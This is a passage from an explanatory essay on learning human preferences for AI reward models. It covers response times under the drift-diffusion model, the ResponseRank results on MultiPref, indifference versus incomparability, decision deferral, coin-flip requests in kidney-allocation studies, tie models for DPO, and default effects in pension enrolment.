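The last column of the first table shows where timing choices helps most. It applies Sawarni and colleagues' formulas for the random error of each kind of estimate to one pair of options that a person judges many times. When the gap is 4, the person picks the worse option about once in 3,000 choices. Untimed choices are then almost useless for telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 5, but the mean time still differs, at 0.25 for a gap of 4 and 0.20 for a gap of 5. When the gap is 0.2, the mean time is only 1% shorter than for a tie, so timing the choices adds very little.

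This means response times are most useful for distinguishing strong preferences from very strong ones. A long hesitation can suggest that the gap is small, but it's poor evidence about whether a small preference exists. The model also has no state for incomparability, so it would classify a person who hesitates because they have no ranking as close to indifferent.

### A result that needs fewer assumptions

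Everything so far assumes that the drift-diffusion model is right. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved a more general result in *Time Will Tell* (2021). In their framework, the gap in utility between two options varies randomly each time a person faces them. The person chooses whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, and chooses faster when the gap is larger. The option they prefer is the one with the higher utility on average.

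Suppose tea is ahead by 0.5 on 70% of mornings and coffee is ahead by 2 on the rest. The person takes tea 70% of the time, but coffee is ahead on average, by 0.25. Observing more choices would only strengthen the mistaken conclusion that tea is ahead on average. The Boltzmann rule excludes cases like this by assuming the noise is symmetric, which choices alone can't confirm.

Response times sometimes make that assumption unnecessary. The theorem compares how often the person has taken each drink by a given deadline. If they have taken tea at least as often as coffee by every possible deadline, they must value tea at least as much as coffee on average. This is because the choices made by a given deadline are those where the gap was at least a certain size. If gaps of at least that size favour tea at least as often as coffee, whatever the size, the average gap can't favour coffee.

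In the example, tea fails the test at short deadlines because all the fastest choices are for coffee, and coffee fails at long deadlines because by then the person has chosen tea more often. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than being confidently wrong from counting choices. It requires no particular shape for the noise and no formula for converting seconds into reward, but larger gaps must always produce faster choices.

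### Learning rewards from timed choices

Most preference datasets contain each pair of options only once, so a system can't divide the average choice by the average time for that pair. It has to predict the mean time from the features of the options, and those predictions will contain errors. Sawarni and colleagues first consider an obvious method, which looks for the reward gap r that minimises the average of

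(Y − r·t)²

where t is the predicted mean time. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true mean time is 0.48, but the system's prediction is 20% too low. The method will then estimate the gap as 2.5, which is 25% too high.

Their improved method adds a correction. It starts with a rough estimate of the gap, r̃, which can come from the choices alone, and minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)·r̃ − r·t)²

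Here T is the time the person actually took. If the predicted times are too low, T − t is positive on average, and the new term removes most of the resulting error. With the same 20% mistake in the predicted time and a rough estimate of 1.8, the method gives 2.05.

For a single pair, the remaining error is (t₀ − t)·(r₀ − r̃)/t, where t₀ and r₀ are the true values. It is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r̃, so it is small when both are small and zero when either is zero. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. It lets the system use a fairly crude model of response times without adding much error to the reward estimates.

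A simple case suggests that a wrong value for non-decision time can have more than a second-order effect, contrary to what Sawarni and colleagues state. Suppose every recorded time includes an extra 0.1 units of reading, and the system learns to predict times from these records. Its predictions then match the records on average, so the correction term does nothing. The estimate of a gap of 2 falls to 1.66, and that of a gap of 0.2 falls to 0.18. Reading time makes preferences look weaker, especially strong ones, because their decision times are the shortest.

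All the experiments in the paper use simulated response times. One uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 examples of images that people requested by text description. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated choices and response times from them. The corrected method had clearly lower error than both the uncorrected method and one that used only choices.

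In another simulation, the researchers varied the boundary without giving the methods its value. At the highest setting, the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with the uncorrected method and 10.1 with the corrected one. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used the learned rewards to pick between new options. The loss from wrong picks was 0.38 with choices alone and about 0.31 with either method that used decision times. These simulations show that the method works if people decide as the model describes, but they don't test whether people decide that way.

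### Averaging over people who disagree

Developers usually pool answers from many anonymous raters and fit one reward function to them. Suppose 70% of raters have a gap of 0.5 in favour of tea, 30% have a gap of 2 in favour of coffee, and everyone has a boundary of 1. About 52% of their answers will favour tea, and the Bradley-Terry model will estimate a gap of 0.03 in favour of tea. The mean of the raters' actual gaps, however, is 0.25 in favour of coffee.

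Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't solve this. It puts tea ahead by 0.04, because the identity applies to a single gap and not to a mixture of gaps. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) show how to recover the true average. They give each choice a weight that depends on its response time, count tea as positive and coffee as negative, and take the mean. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3 for a choice that takes 0.25 units, about 1 at 0.5 units, 0.16 at 1 unit and almost nothing at 2 units.

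In the example, the coffee drinkers' quick answers count much more than the tea drinkers' slow ones, so the total favours coffee. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weighting that gives the right average for every mixture of preferences. It works even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

The weights depend on the boundary, which nobody can observe directly, so the method estimates it from the fastest responses. Very fast choices are rarer when the boundary is higher, and the rate at which they disappear shows where the boundary is. The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If caution varies between people, the estimate settles on the boundary of the least cautious people, however few they are.

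Non-decision time is a problem here too, because even a constant delay for everyone makes the basic boundary estimate grow without limit as the sample gets larger. Echenique and colleagues give a modified version that can handle a constant delay, but they leave delays that vary between people or questions for future work.

The method also assumes that we can compare how much different people want things, because it aims at a utilitarian average. Economists have long doubted that choices can support such comparisons. Echenique and colleagues use decision speed as the common scale, so someone who decides faster because they care more gets more influence. But someone who is quick by temperament, or who answers carelessly to finish the job, would also get more influence.

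Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real decisions collected by other researchers. On each trial, a person chose between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 delayed by between one day and a year. The data included 13,793 choices by 98 people. The methods had to use anonymous samples to recover the average of these people's individual preferences, as estimated from each person's own choices.

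The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the features have the same relative weights in two sets of preferences. The method that used only choices levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, while the method that also used times reached 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The result is encouraging because the times came from real people, but both scores were very high, and each decision involved only two features, the amount and the delay.

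An alternative to averaging is to adapt to each new person from a few of their choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves a limit on doing this without response times, but only for a deliberately simple transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. This transformer has a single layer, and its summary of a person's choices flattens out for strong preferences. It then applies one fixed linear conversion, which can't undo the flattening for everyone. But with enough varied choices from one person, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's rewards under the paper's assumptions. The theorem therefore shows a weakness of this transformer more than a general limit on what choices can reveal.

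### How people's response times behave

Laboratory studies generally support the prediction that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) lists studies that found this for gambles, delayed rewards, social decisions and food.

In *Revealed Strength of Preference* (2019), Arkady Konovalov and Ian Krajbich investigated whether the relationship between response time and strength of preference is strong enough to be useful. Other things also affect response times, so the relationship could hold on average and still be a poor guide to any particular person. The researchers found that even when everyone made the same choice, they could rank people by response time and predict their other decisions.

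If everyone in a group turns down the same gamble, their choices show no difference between them. But the person who took longest to refuse was probably the closest to accepting, and is a good candidate to accept a slightly better gamble. Konovalov and Krajbich also showed, as a proof of concept, that they could estimate individual preferences from response times alone.

They also used response times to predict reversals. People who were slow on a problem the first time were more likely to switch when they faced it again. Slow choices predict reversals because they tend to come from people and problems with small gaps, where the next choice could easily go the other way. The basic drift-diffusion model doesn't imply that slow choices are mistakes, because if the gap and the boundary are fixed, a wrong choice takes just as long on average as a right one.

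A long response time doesn't mean a decision is important, either. Gates and colleagues describe experiments in which people had limited total time and earned money from each choice. They spent too long on choices between options of similar value, where little was at stake, and earned more when the experimenters imposed a cutoff. A system that took long deliberation as a sign that someone cared a great deal about the outcome would have mistaken these low-stakes choices for important ones.

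Some psychologists interpret speed differently. In dual-process theories, a fast choice comes from intuition and a slow one from deliberation, so a quick answer might be an impulse that the person would reject on reflection. Gates and colleagues favor preference strength as the explanation for differences in speed, and cite work showing that it can account for findings others had attributed to two processes. Which account is right matters considerably for a system that learns from quick clicks.

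### How people read other people's delays

People seem to use response times in everyday life to judge what others prefer. Gates and colleagues give the example of a friend who immediately chooses a film over a hike, but thinks for a while before choosing a film over a museum. The choices show only that she likes the film best. Her delay suggests that the second choice was closer, so she probably prefers the museum to the hike, although nobody has asked her to compare the two.

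The researchers modelled this by inverting the drift-diffusion model to infer preferences from choices and response times. An observer starts with a bell-shaped prior over how much the friend likes each option, then does a Bayesian update using the joint probability of her choice and response time. If she chooses the film over the hike quickly but over the museum slowly, she probably likes the film much more than the hike and only slightly more than the museum.

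Gates and colleagues tested whether people's judgements followed this pattern:

- **Strength.** Participants inferred a stronger preference for the chosen item when the decision-maker had spent less time on the choice.
- **New choices.** They used earlier response times to predict a choice between two items they had not seen the person compare, even when the earlier choices alone gave no information about it.
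- **State of mind.** They took account of whether the decision-maker was being cautious or careless, and drew weaker conclusions when the person was careless.

The third result is consistent with the role of the boundary. A quick decision by a cautious person is good evidence of a strong preference, because they would normally wait, whereas a careless person decides quickly even when their preference is weak. Developers who use response times to train reward models rarely know how cautious their raters are.

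As with the onlookers who watched dots move through mazes, these experiments show how people interpret behaviour, not whether they are right. But if people expect others to notice their hesitation, they may speed up to seem enthusiastic or pause to seem thoughtful, which makes the delay weaker evidence of what they want.

### Response times on text comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues ran the most direct test on the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences among otherwise similar comparisons, and it doesn't rely on the drift-diffusion model.

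The method divides the comparisons into groups, for instance by rater, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps than slower ones in the same group. This uses only the order of the response times, so it needs no rule for converting seconds into reward. If someone made three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, the method favours the largest gap for the first and the smallest for the third.

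The training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. The model fills each place in the ranking in turn, choosing each remaining comparison with probability proportional to the exponential of its gap. An artificial entry with a gap of zero always comes last, which pushes the reward of the chosen option above that of the other option in every comparison. When a group contains only one comparison, the method is the same as Bradley-Terry.

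Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times with the drift-diffusion model and made some groups of raters much faster than others. With the full training set, a method that used only choices predicted new choices correctly 76.3% of the time. ResponseRank, which also uses response times, reached 77.7% when it compared times within groups, but only 69.9% when it pooled all raters. When raters differ in speed, pooling their response times can therefore make predictions less accurate than ignoring the times altogether.

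The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, with each pair judged by four people from a group of 227. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, into reward models, giving each one a single judgement per pair and some signal of preference strength. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

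| Signal of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None, choices only | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Strength stated by the rater | 53.2 |
| Agreement between raters | 55.6 |

Training with response times did no better than training with a random ranking, and both did about 5 points worse than training on choices alone. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, the model trained with response times scored 72.4%, slightly better than the choices-only model's 70.9%. But the model trained with a random ranking scored 72.2%, so the improvement probably came from the training method rather than the response times.

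Agreement between raters added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2, so ResponseRank can use a good signal of strength. With agreement, it also matched the choices-only score using about 30% fewer pairs. The saving is less impressive than it sounds, because measuring agreement required four people to judge every pair. Response times would take far less effort to collect if they worked as a signal.

### Why the times were uninformative

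The times recorded in MultiPref include the time raters spent saying how strong their preference was, judging the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justifying their preferences. A rater might have known at once which answer was better and then spent several minutes explaining why, so these are not response times in the sense of the drift-diffusion model.

Reading also took up a large part of the time. For a typical rater, the correlation between time taken and text length was 0.47. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement as a stand-in for true preference strength, and its correlation with time was −0.05 across the whole dataset. Faster judgements went with more agreement, as expected, but only very weakly.

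Differences between raters can hide a real effect. If one person does everything at half the speed of another, all their preferences will look weaker. Caution has a similar effect, and it can change from one session to the next or when someone is short of time. For a person with a gap of 1, raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases the average decision time from 0.76 to 1.93 units, even though they want the option just as much and choose it more reliably. The timing of an intervention, such as grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car, is even harder to interpret because the situation keeps changing while the person decides.

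The usual remedy is to compare times only within similar groups, as ResponseRank does. Comparing each rater only with themselves removes lasting differences in speed and caution, and grouping by text length should remove much of the effect of reading time. This barely helped in MultiPref, where comparing within raters strengthened the typical correlation between time and agreement from −0.05 to −0.08, and also grouping by length returned it to −0.05.

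The last step backfired because length was itself a weak clue to the strength of a preference. Raters tended to agree slightly less about longer texts, so removing the effect of length also removed some of the little information the times gave about strength. Finer groups also leave fewer comparisons to rank in each. When the researchers divided each rater's work into 32 bands of length, 42% of the comparisons were alone in their group, so their times couldn't be used.

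Grouping also can't account for causes of delay that vary within a group. A rater may take longer over one answer because it contains a calculation to check, or because a message arrives on their phone. These delays don't reflect how strongly the rater prefers the answer they choose, and their causes don't show up in a record of who the rater was and how long the text was.

The result is therefore strong evidence against using total time on a long form to measure preference strength. It is less informative about timing a rater only from when they finish reading to when they click on one of two answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest testing datasets with simpler procedures like this. Such a test should also include the tied answers, which made up 26% of the MultiPref judgements in their sample and which they left out of both training and testing. If the drift-diffusion model is roughly right,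 raters should have hesitated longest over these comparisons.

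## Refusing to choose and staying with the default

Some people who are offered tea or coffee take neither. They say they can't decide, tick "about the same" on a form, or walk away. Neither the Boltzmann formula nor the drift-diffusion model includes these responses. A modeller can add "neither" as an option but must then assign it a reward, and the right number depends on why the person declined.

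### Telling a tie from a missing ranking

Indifference and incomparability can look the same from outside, but a small improvement to one option can help tell them apart. If someone values tea and coffee exactly equally, adding a biscuit to either one should make them choose it. If they have no ranking of the two, a biscuit probably won't decide the choice. Danan's *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested in 1954 that small sums of money could reveal indifference in this way.

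| The person's view | Biscuit with the tea | Biscuit with the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers tea | Takes tea | Takes tea |
| Values them equally | Takes tea | Takes coffee |
| Has no ranking | Still undecided | Still undecided |

The improvement has to be small, because a large enough one would settle almost any choice, but it also has to be noticeable. Duncan Luce described people who prefer one option to another only when its value is higher by more than some threshold. If a biscuit is worth less than the threshold, such a person may stay undecided even though they value the drinks almost equally, and a researcher using the test would wrongly conclude that they have no ranking.

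Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, built a theory of choice around the distinction, and rejected the common belief among economists that the preferences behind a person's choices must be complete. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, later applied it to people who choose differently on different occasions. On their definition, a person is indifferent between x and y if they strictly prefer neither and, for every other option z,

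x ≻ z exactly when y ≻ z, and z ≻ x exactly when z ≻ y

where ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". In other words, the person treats x and y the same way in every other comparison. If they prefer neither but some z separates the two, they are indecisive.

Suppose, to adapt an example from Ok and Tserenjigmid, that someone chooses coffee and plain tea equally often, and coffee and tea with a biscuit equally often, but always chooses tea with a biscuit over plain tea. This person is not indifferent between coffee and plain tea, because they would then prefer tea with a biscuit to coffee as well. No complete ranking fits these choices, because it would have to rank coffee equal to both kinds of tea while ranking one kind of tea above the other.

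The standard theory rules out this pattern through the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under the axiom, if a person sometimes chooses x when y is available, then whenever they might choose y from a menu that also contains x, they might choose x too. Our drinker sometimes takes plain tea over coffee, and sometimes takes coffee when all three drinks are available, so they should sometimes take plain tea from all three. They never do, because they would rather have the biscuit as well. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom so that x has to be a possible choice only if, for each thing the person might choose from the menu, they sometimes choose x when that thing is available. The drinker never chooses plain tea when tea with a biscuit is available, so the weaker axiom allows the pattern.

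The Boltzmann model handles these choices badly. It ranks all three drinks, although the person can rank only two of them. With equal numbers of each comparison and β at 1, the best fit puts tea with a biscuit 0.76 above coffee, and coffee 0.76 above plain tea. The model therefore predicts that the person will choose coffee over plain tea 68% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, and more data of the same kind won't correct this error.

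Noise also causes problems for the test. The choice-theoretic version depends on whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that a Boltzmann chooser, who takes every option occasionally, trivially passes as indifferent between everything. They therefore treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. Savage's version also needs a lot of data when choices are noisy. If a biscuit is worth 0.1 and β is 1, someone who values the drinks equally will take the one with the biscuit only 52.5% of the time. It would take about 3,000 choices to have a good chance of telling that apart from 50%.

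A more direct approach is to let people choose both options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, analysed the choices of 138 people who each saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs and could select as many items as they liked from each. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random for payment. Anyone who had selected everything on that menu got a random item from it, which made it risky to include something they liked less. Anyone who had selected only some items and now wanted one they had left out lost part of a cash reward. Participants selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to fitting a complete ranking, and 83% of the best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie.

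Ties therefore seem to be common, and a system that allows only strict preferences will miss them. But a person who has no ranking of the two items might also select both. The design encourages honest answers from people whose preferences are complete, but it can't by itself show that everyone has complete preferences.

### Putting off the decision

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir investigated when people put off a choice. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) retells one of their problems, in which participants imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the shop offered a popular Sony CD player for $99, well below its list price, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When it also offered an Aiwa player for $169, again well below list price, 46% said they would wait.

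If people simply take the option with the highest value, adding a second player shouldn't make more of them wait. It can't make the best available option worse, so people who would have bought the Sony should still buy something. Tversky and Shafir's explanation was that the cheaper player and the more expensive one each had something in its favour, and people put off the choice to avoid this conflict. When the second player was clearly worse than the Sony, only 24% waited.

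Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, proposed instead that whether people put off a decision depends on how close the options are in overall attractiveness, and that the number of features they have to trade off makes little difference. In the first study, students considered buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop or an electric shaver, and could also look for more information or other brands. In the second, 300 students chose among four kinds of product after everyone had looked at the same list of five alternatives, which made it less likely that a second option affected people by changing their beliefs about what else was on sale. The figures below show the share who put off the decision, averaged across the four products in each study.

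| Options on offer | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive product | 41% | 36% |
| Two equally attractive products, differing more | 51% | 48% |
| Two equally attractive products, differing less | 53% | 47% |
| One attractive product and one clearly worse | 28% | 18% |

In the first study, the options that differed more did so on four features instead of two, and in the second they had larger differences between features. Neither increase had much effect on deferral, which supports Dhar's explanation over Tversky and Shafir's.

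Dhar also asked 30 students to think aloud. When two products were equally attractive, students who put off the choice expressed an average of 2.6 thoughts in favour of one and 2.4 in favour of the other, while those who chose expressed 2.6 in favour of the chosen product and 1.4 in favour of the other. In a fourth study, students who first rated every feature of two attractive products found them closer in attractiveness, and put off the choice 17 percentage points more often, than students who did not. The products were the same in both conditions, so a system that treated deferral as a fixed fact about the products would have reached two different conclusions about them.

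If these results held up, a system could treat deferral as evidence that the options differ little in reward, as it might with a slow choice. But 40 later replications, with more than 26,000 participants in total, cast doubt on the link between conflict and deferral, including in Tversky and Shafir's main comparisons. The early results are some evidence that deferral can depend on the options offered, but weaker evidence that it reliably does.

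People may also refuse to choose because they care a great deal about the result, rather than because they have no preference. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting had no material benefit and cost them money. This did not happen when one option was clearly best.

People probably also defer sometimes because they have no ranking of the options. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that, in one group, a model of incomplete preferences better explained the behaviour of most participants who sometimes deferred. In this model, a person chooses when one option is better than all the others on the menu and defers otherwise. The choices they do make are fully consistent. A system that only saw this person when they were pressed to choose would also receive answers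 to the questions they couldn't settle, and nothing would distinguish those answers from the rest.

### Asking for a coin flip

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues studied refusals to choose in a moral decision in *Indecision Modeling* (2020). Participants compared two imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney, knowing each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin".

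The first study used 15 pairs of patients and 122 participants. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether two simple ways of handling requests for a coin flip give the same result as making everyone choose. One method counts each request as half a vote for each patient, on the common assumption that people decline to choose only when the options are about equal. The other discards these answers. The last column of the table converts each share into a Boltzmann reward gap, with β = 1.

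| Method | Votes for the more popular patient | Implied gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has to choose | 83% | 1.6 |
| Coin flips allowed, then discarded | 89% | 2.1 |
| Coin flips allowed, then split in half | 77% | 1.2 |

The differences were statistically significant. Matching the group that had to choose would require counting about 71% of the coin flips as choices for the more popular patient. So if the two groups were alike, most people who wanted a coin flip would have favoured that patient too, though by a smaller majority than the people who chose voluntarily.

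The option these people chose was worded as a request for a coin flip, so they may have wanted one. The result shows only that their request can't be used to infer the choice they would have made under pressure. It leaves open whether a decision-maker should respect the request or that choice.

People can answer very differently when they are allowed to ask for a coin flip. On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could ask for one did so, while 54 of the 60 who had to choose picked the same patient. A Boltzmann system trained only on the forced answers would infer a gap of 2.2 between the patients, which looks like a strong preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred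 a coin flip when they could have one. They may have noticed the extra drink and still thought it a bad reason to let someone die, but a system trained on the forced answers would learn to favor the lighter drinker.

In the second study, each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. McElfresh and colleagues used the answers to compare several models of why people decline. Each model gives a score to the first patient, the second patient and the coin flip, then applies the Boltzmann rule to the three scores, with β set to 1.

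In the simplest model, the first patient's score is their value minus the second patient's, the second patient's score is the negative of that, and the coin flip has a fixed score λ. If λ is 0.7, someone who values the patients equally asks for a coin flip 50% of the time. If the two values differ by 2, that falls to 21%.

In the other models, different things raise the score of a coin flip. People might decline to choose because they value both patients highly and can't bear to turn either away, because neither seems good enough, or because neither is better on every feature. The researchers also included, mainly for completeness, a model in which people decline when the patients are far apart in value.

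They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The table covers the 106 participants who asked for a coin flip at least once. The last column shows the average probability each model gave to people's actual answers, converted from its median test score. Spreading the probability evenly would give 33%.

| When people ask for a coin flip | Best fit for | Probability of actual answers |
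|---|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 27% | 43% |
| They value both patients highly | 21% | 44% |
| The patients are far apart in value | 10% | 41% |
| They value neither patient highly | 8% | 41% |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0% | 39% |
| Standard choice model | 5% | 41% |
| Small neural network | 28% | 32% |

The neural network fitted its training answers almost perfectly but predicted new ones worse than an even spread, so its 28% is weak evidence in its favor. Among the other models, closeness was the most common explanation, but it was far from universal. The differences in the last column are small, and each model had only 20 answers per person to learn from. The study gives good reason not to treat all indecision as a tie, but it is weak evidence about why any particular person declined to choose.

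The answers from the group that had to choose are a further reason for caution, because they fit two opposite accounts of indecision about equally well. One model assumed that people would like to decline when the patients are close, and the other that they would like to decline when the patients are far apart. Both gave about 63% probability to the actual answers.

### Ties in the training data of language models

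Developers who collect comparisons of chatbot answers also encounter undecided raters. They can make these raters choose, discard the undecided comparisons, or use a model that allows ties.

Many datasets are built for strict choices. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sets out the standard format for direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on comparisons without first training a separate reward model. Each record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a less preferred answer. Training then minimises the average of

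−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w and r_l are the rewards implied by the language model for the winning and losing answers, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 0.13 when the winner is ahead by 2, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. If a rater had to pick between two answers they thought equally good, training will still push those answers apart.

When raters break ties at random, these errors should roughly cancel out over many similar pairs. But the kidney experiment suggests that forced answers are often not random. Many raters might slightly favour longer or more confident answers, even in pairs they would have called a tie if they could. Training would then turn this slight tendency into a consistent preference.

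Discarding ties avoids that problem but makes the raters look more decided than they were. Suppose 40% of raters prefer answer A, 20% prefer answer B and 40% call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 67% of the time and the Boltzmann gap is 0.69. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments with video clips, A wins 60% of the time and the gap is 0.41.

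The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model with a separate probability for ties in 1967. In the notation used here, with β at 1, it gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θ·exp(−gap))

where the gap is A's reward minus B's. The formula for B reverses the sign of the gap, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. When θ is 2 and the gap is zero, A, B and a tie each have a probability of one third. With a gap of 2, they have probabilities of 79%, 6% and 15%. A recorded tie is now evidence that the gap is small, and training can use it.

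*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested this approach on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made performance worse, but adding them did not when a tie model replaced Bradley-Terry. The ties also kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. These results are a reason to keep ties in the training data, but they don't show that ties make a model much better.

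*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphDPO, a method for data in which a prompt has several ranked answers. GraphDPO arranges the answers in layers from best to worst. Answers with the same rating share a layer, and so do answers that nobody can compare. Training pushes higher layers above lower ones, but answers in the same layer are not linked, so those pairs contribute nothing to the loss.

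Leaving a pair out of the loss suits incomparability better than it suits a tie. If raters think two answers are equally good, a tie model can use that judgment to bring the answers' rewards together. If raters have no ranking, bringing the rewards together is a mistake, as the small-improvement test shows. A system that has learned that two answers are exactly equal will predict that any small improvement to one makes it the better answer, but raters who had no ranking may still have none after the improvement. GraphDPO does not directly train the model to treat such a pair as equal or ranked, although the two rewards will still differ by some amount and the language model still has to produce one answer or the other.

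Researchers cannot treat each case correctly if they give raters only one button for both, or if they discard the "unable to compare" answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

### When doing nothing has a result

In the cases so far, the data recorded a refusal to choose, even if only as a blank or a tick in the middle box. When someone else has set a default for people who don't choose, the data no longer record the refusal.

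Retirement saving is the best-known case. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that changed the default for its pension plan. Earlier employees had to sign up to save. The company enrolled new employees automatically, put 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund, and let them change the rate or leave the plan. Far more of them took part than earlier employees had. Many also kept the 3% rate and the low-risk fund, a combination few employees had picked before the change.

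A system that recorded only where each employee's money went would infer that the new employees had very different tastes from the old ones. Madrian and Shea argued that some employees kept the default out of inertia, while others took it as the company's recommendation. Neither group had compared 3% with the other rates and preferred it.

The same thing can happen with a privacy setting or a box that an assistant fills in beforehand. Suppose 70% of people end up with option A when A is the default, and 40% do when B is the default. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model gives a gap of 0.85 in favour of A for the first group and 0.41 in favour of B for the second. The inferred preference reverses even though only the default changed.

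Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck developed a way to recover preferences from data like this in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020). Their method focuses on consistent choosers, the people who would end up with the same option under either default. Researchers can't observe one person under both defaults at once, but they can compare two similar groups, each given a different default, to work out what share of people consistently choose each option. This works if nobody picks A only because B is the default, or B only because A is.

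When B is the default, 40% end up with A. They must then want A enough to switch, so they are consistent choosers of A. When A is the default, 30% end up with B, and they are consistent choosers of B. The remaining 30% keep whichever option is the default.

| Type of person | Share | Result if A is the default | Result if B is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently chooses A | 40% | A | A |
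| Consistently chooses B | 30% | B | B |
| Keeps the default | 30% | A | B |

Of the 70% who choose consistently, 57% (40 out of 70) prefer A. This is between the 70% who appeared to want A when it was the default and the 40% who appeared to want it when it wasn't.

The estimate assumes that the two groups are alike. If one group consists of people who joined the company after a recession, their choices may differ for reasons unrelated to the default. Assigning defaults at random is the best protection against this. The assumption that nobody acts against the default matters less in this example. If 5% of people always chose the option that was not the default, the shares of consistent choosers would fall to 35% for A and 25% for B, so 58% of consistent choosers would prefer A.

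The preferences of the other 30%, who keep the default, are much harder to establish. Their choices are equally compatible with all of them wanting A or all of them wanting B, so the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It is 57% only if people who keep the default have the same mix of preferences as people who choose consistently.

People who keep the default may well have different preferences from those who choose consistently. They are probably more likely to be new to the job, short of time or unfamiliar with pensions, and people in these groups may also want different things. Goldin and Reck provide tools for studying how keeping the default relates to preferences, and illustrate them with data on automatic enrolment. One possibility is to use characteristics recorded in the data, such as length of service. Suppose half the employees are long-serving,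 and of these, 60% consistently choose A, 30% consistently choose B and 10% keep the default. Among the newer half, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The totals for the company are still 40%, 30% and 30%, but 67% of the consistent choosers in the long-serving half prefer A, against 40% in the newer half. If people who keep the default resemble the consistent choosers in their own half, an estimated 53% of all employees prefer A.

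This correction can account only for measured differences, so within each half, people who keep the default could still differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. Some may also have no preference to recover, because they can't rank the two options or have never thought about them. A better estimate can't settle whether these people "really" want A, because that question has no answer yet.

The preferences of people who keep whichever default they are given matter most for setting the default, because consistent choosers get what they want either way, apart from the effort of switching. If 57% of the people who keep the default want A, making A the default leaves 13% of the population with the wrong option, while making B the default leaves 17%. If only a third of them want A, the figures are 20% and 10%. The right default therefore depends on what these people want, which we can't infer from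 their behaviour.

A system that treats the first count as a measure of preference will never discover the default's effect. It finds that 70% of people have A, infers that A is popular, and keeps A as the default. When the figure is 70% again the next month, the system becomes more confident. If it had started with B as the default, it would have found that 60% of people had B and become just as confident that B was the popular option.

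The feedback gets worse if the system also makes switching harder. Suppose it moves B to a less prominent menu because few people seem to want it, and half of those who would have switched to B now give up. The share with A rises to 85%, and the move looks justified. The people who gave up wanted B as much as before, but the system has recorded their inaction as a preference for A.

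## Changes of mind

When someone pours a coffee, leaves it on the counter and makes tea instead, a system learning their preferences has seen two completed choices that conflict. Depending on why the person switched, it should count both, keep only the later one, or treat the earlier one as the better guide.

The table gives the update for five explanations. In each case, the person values one drink 1 unit more than the other, each drink has a 50% prior probability of being the one they prefer, and β is 1. A single choice of tea would then give a 73% probability that they prefer tea.

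| Reason for the switch from coffee to tea | Probability that they prefer tea |
|---|---|
| Noise: both choices come from one fixed preference | 50% |
| Late evidence: they were still weighing up the drinks when they poured the coffee | 62% |
| Changed valuation: there is a 20% chance that their ranking reversed in between | 61% |
| Temptation: the tea was within reach, and they would have taken it whichever drink they preferred | 27% |
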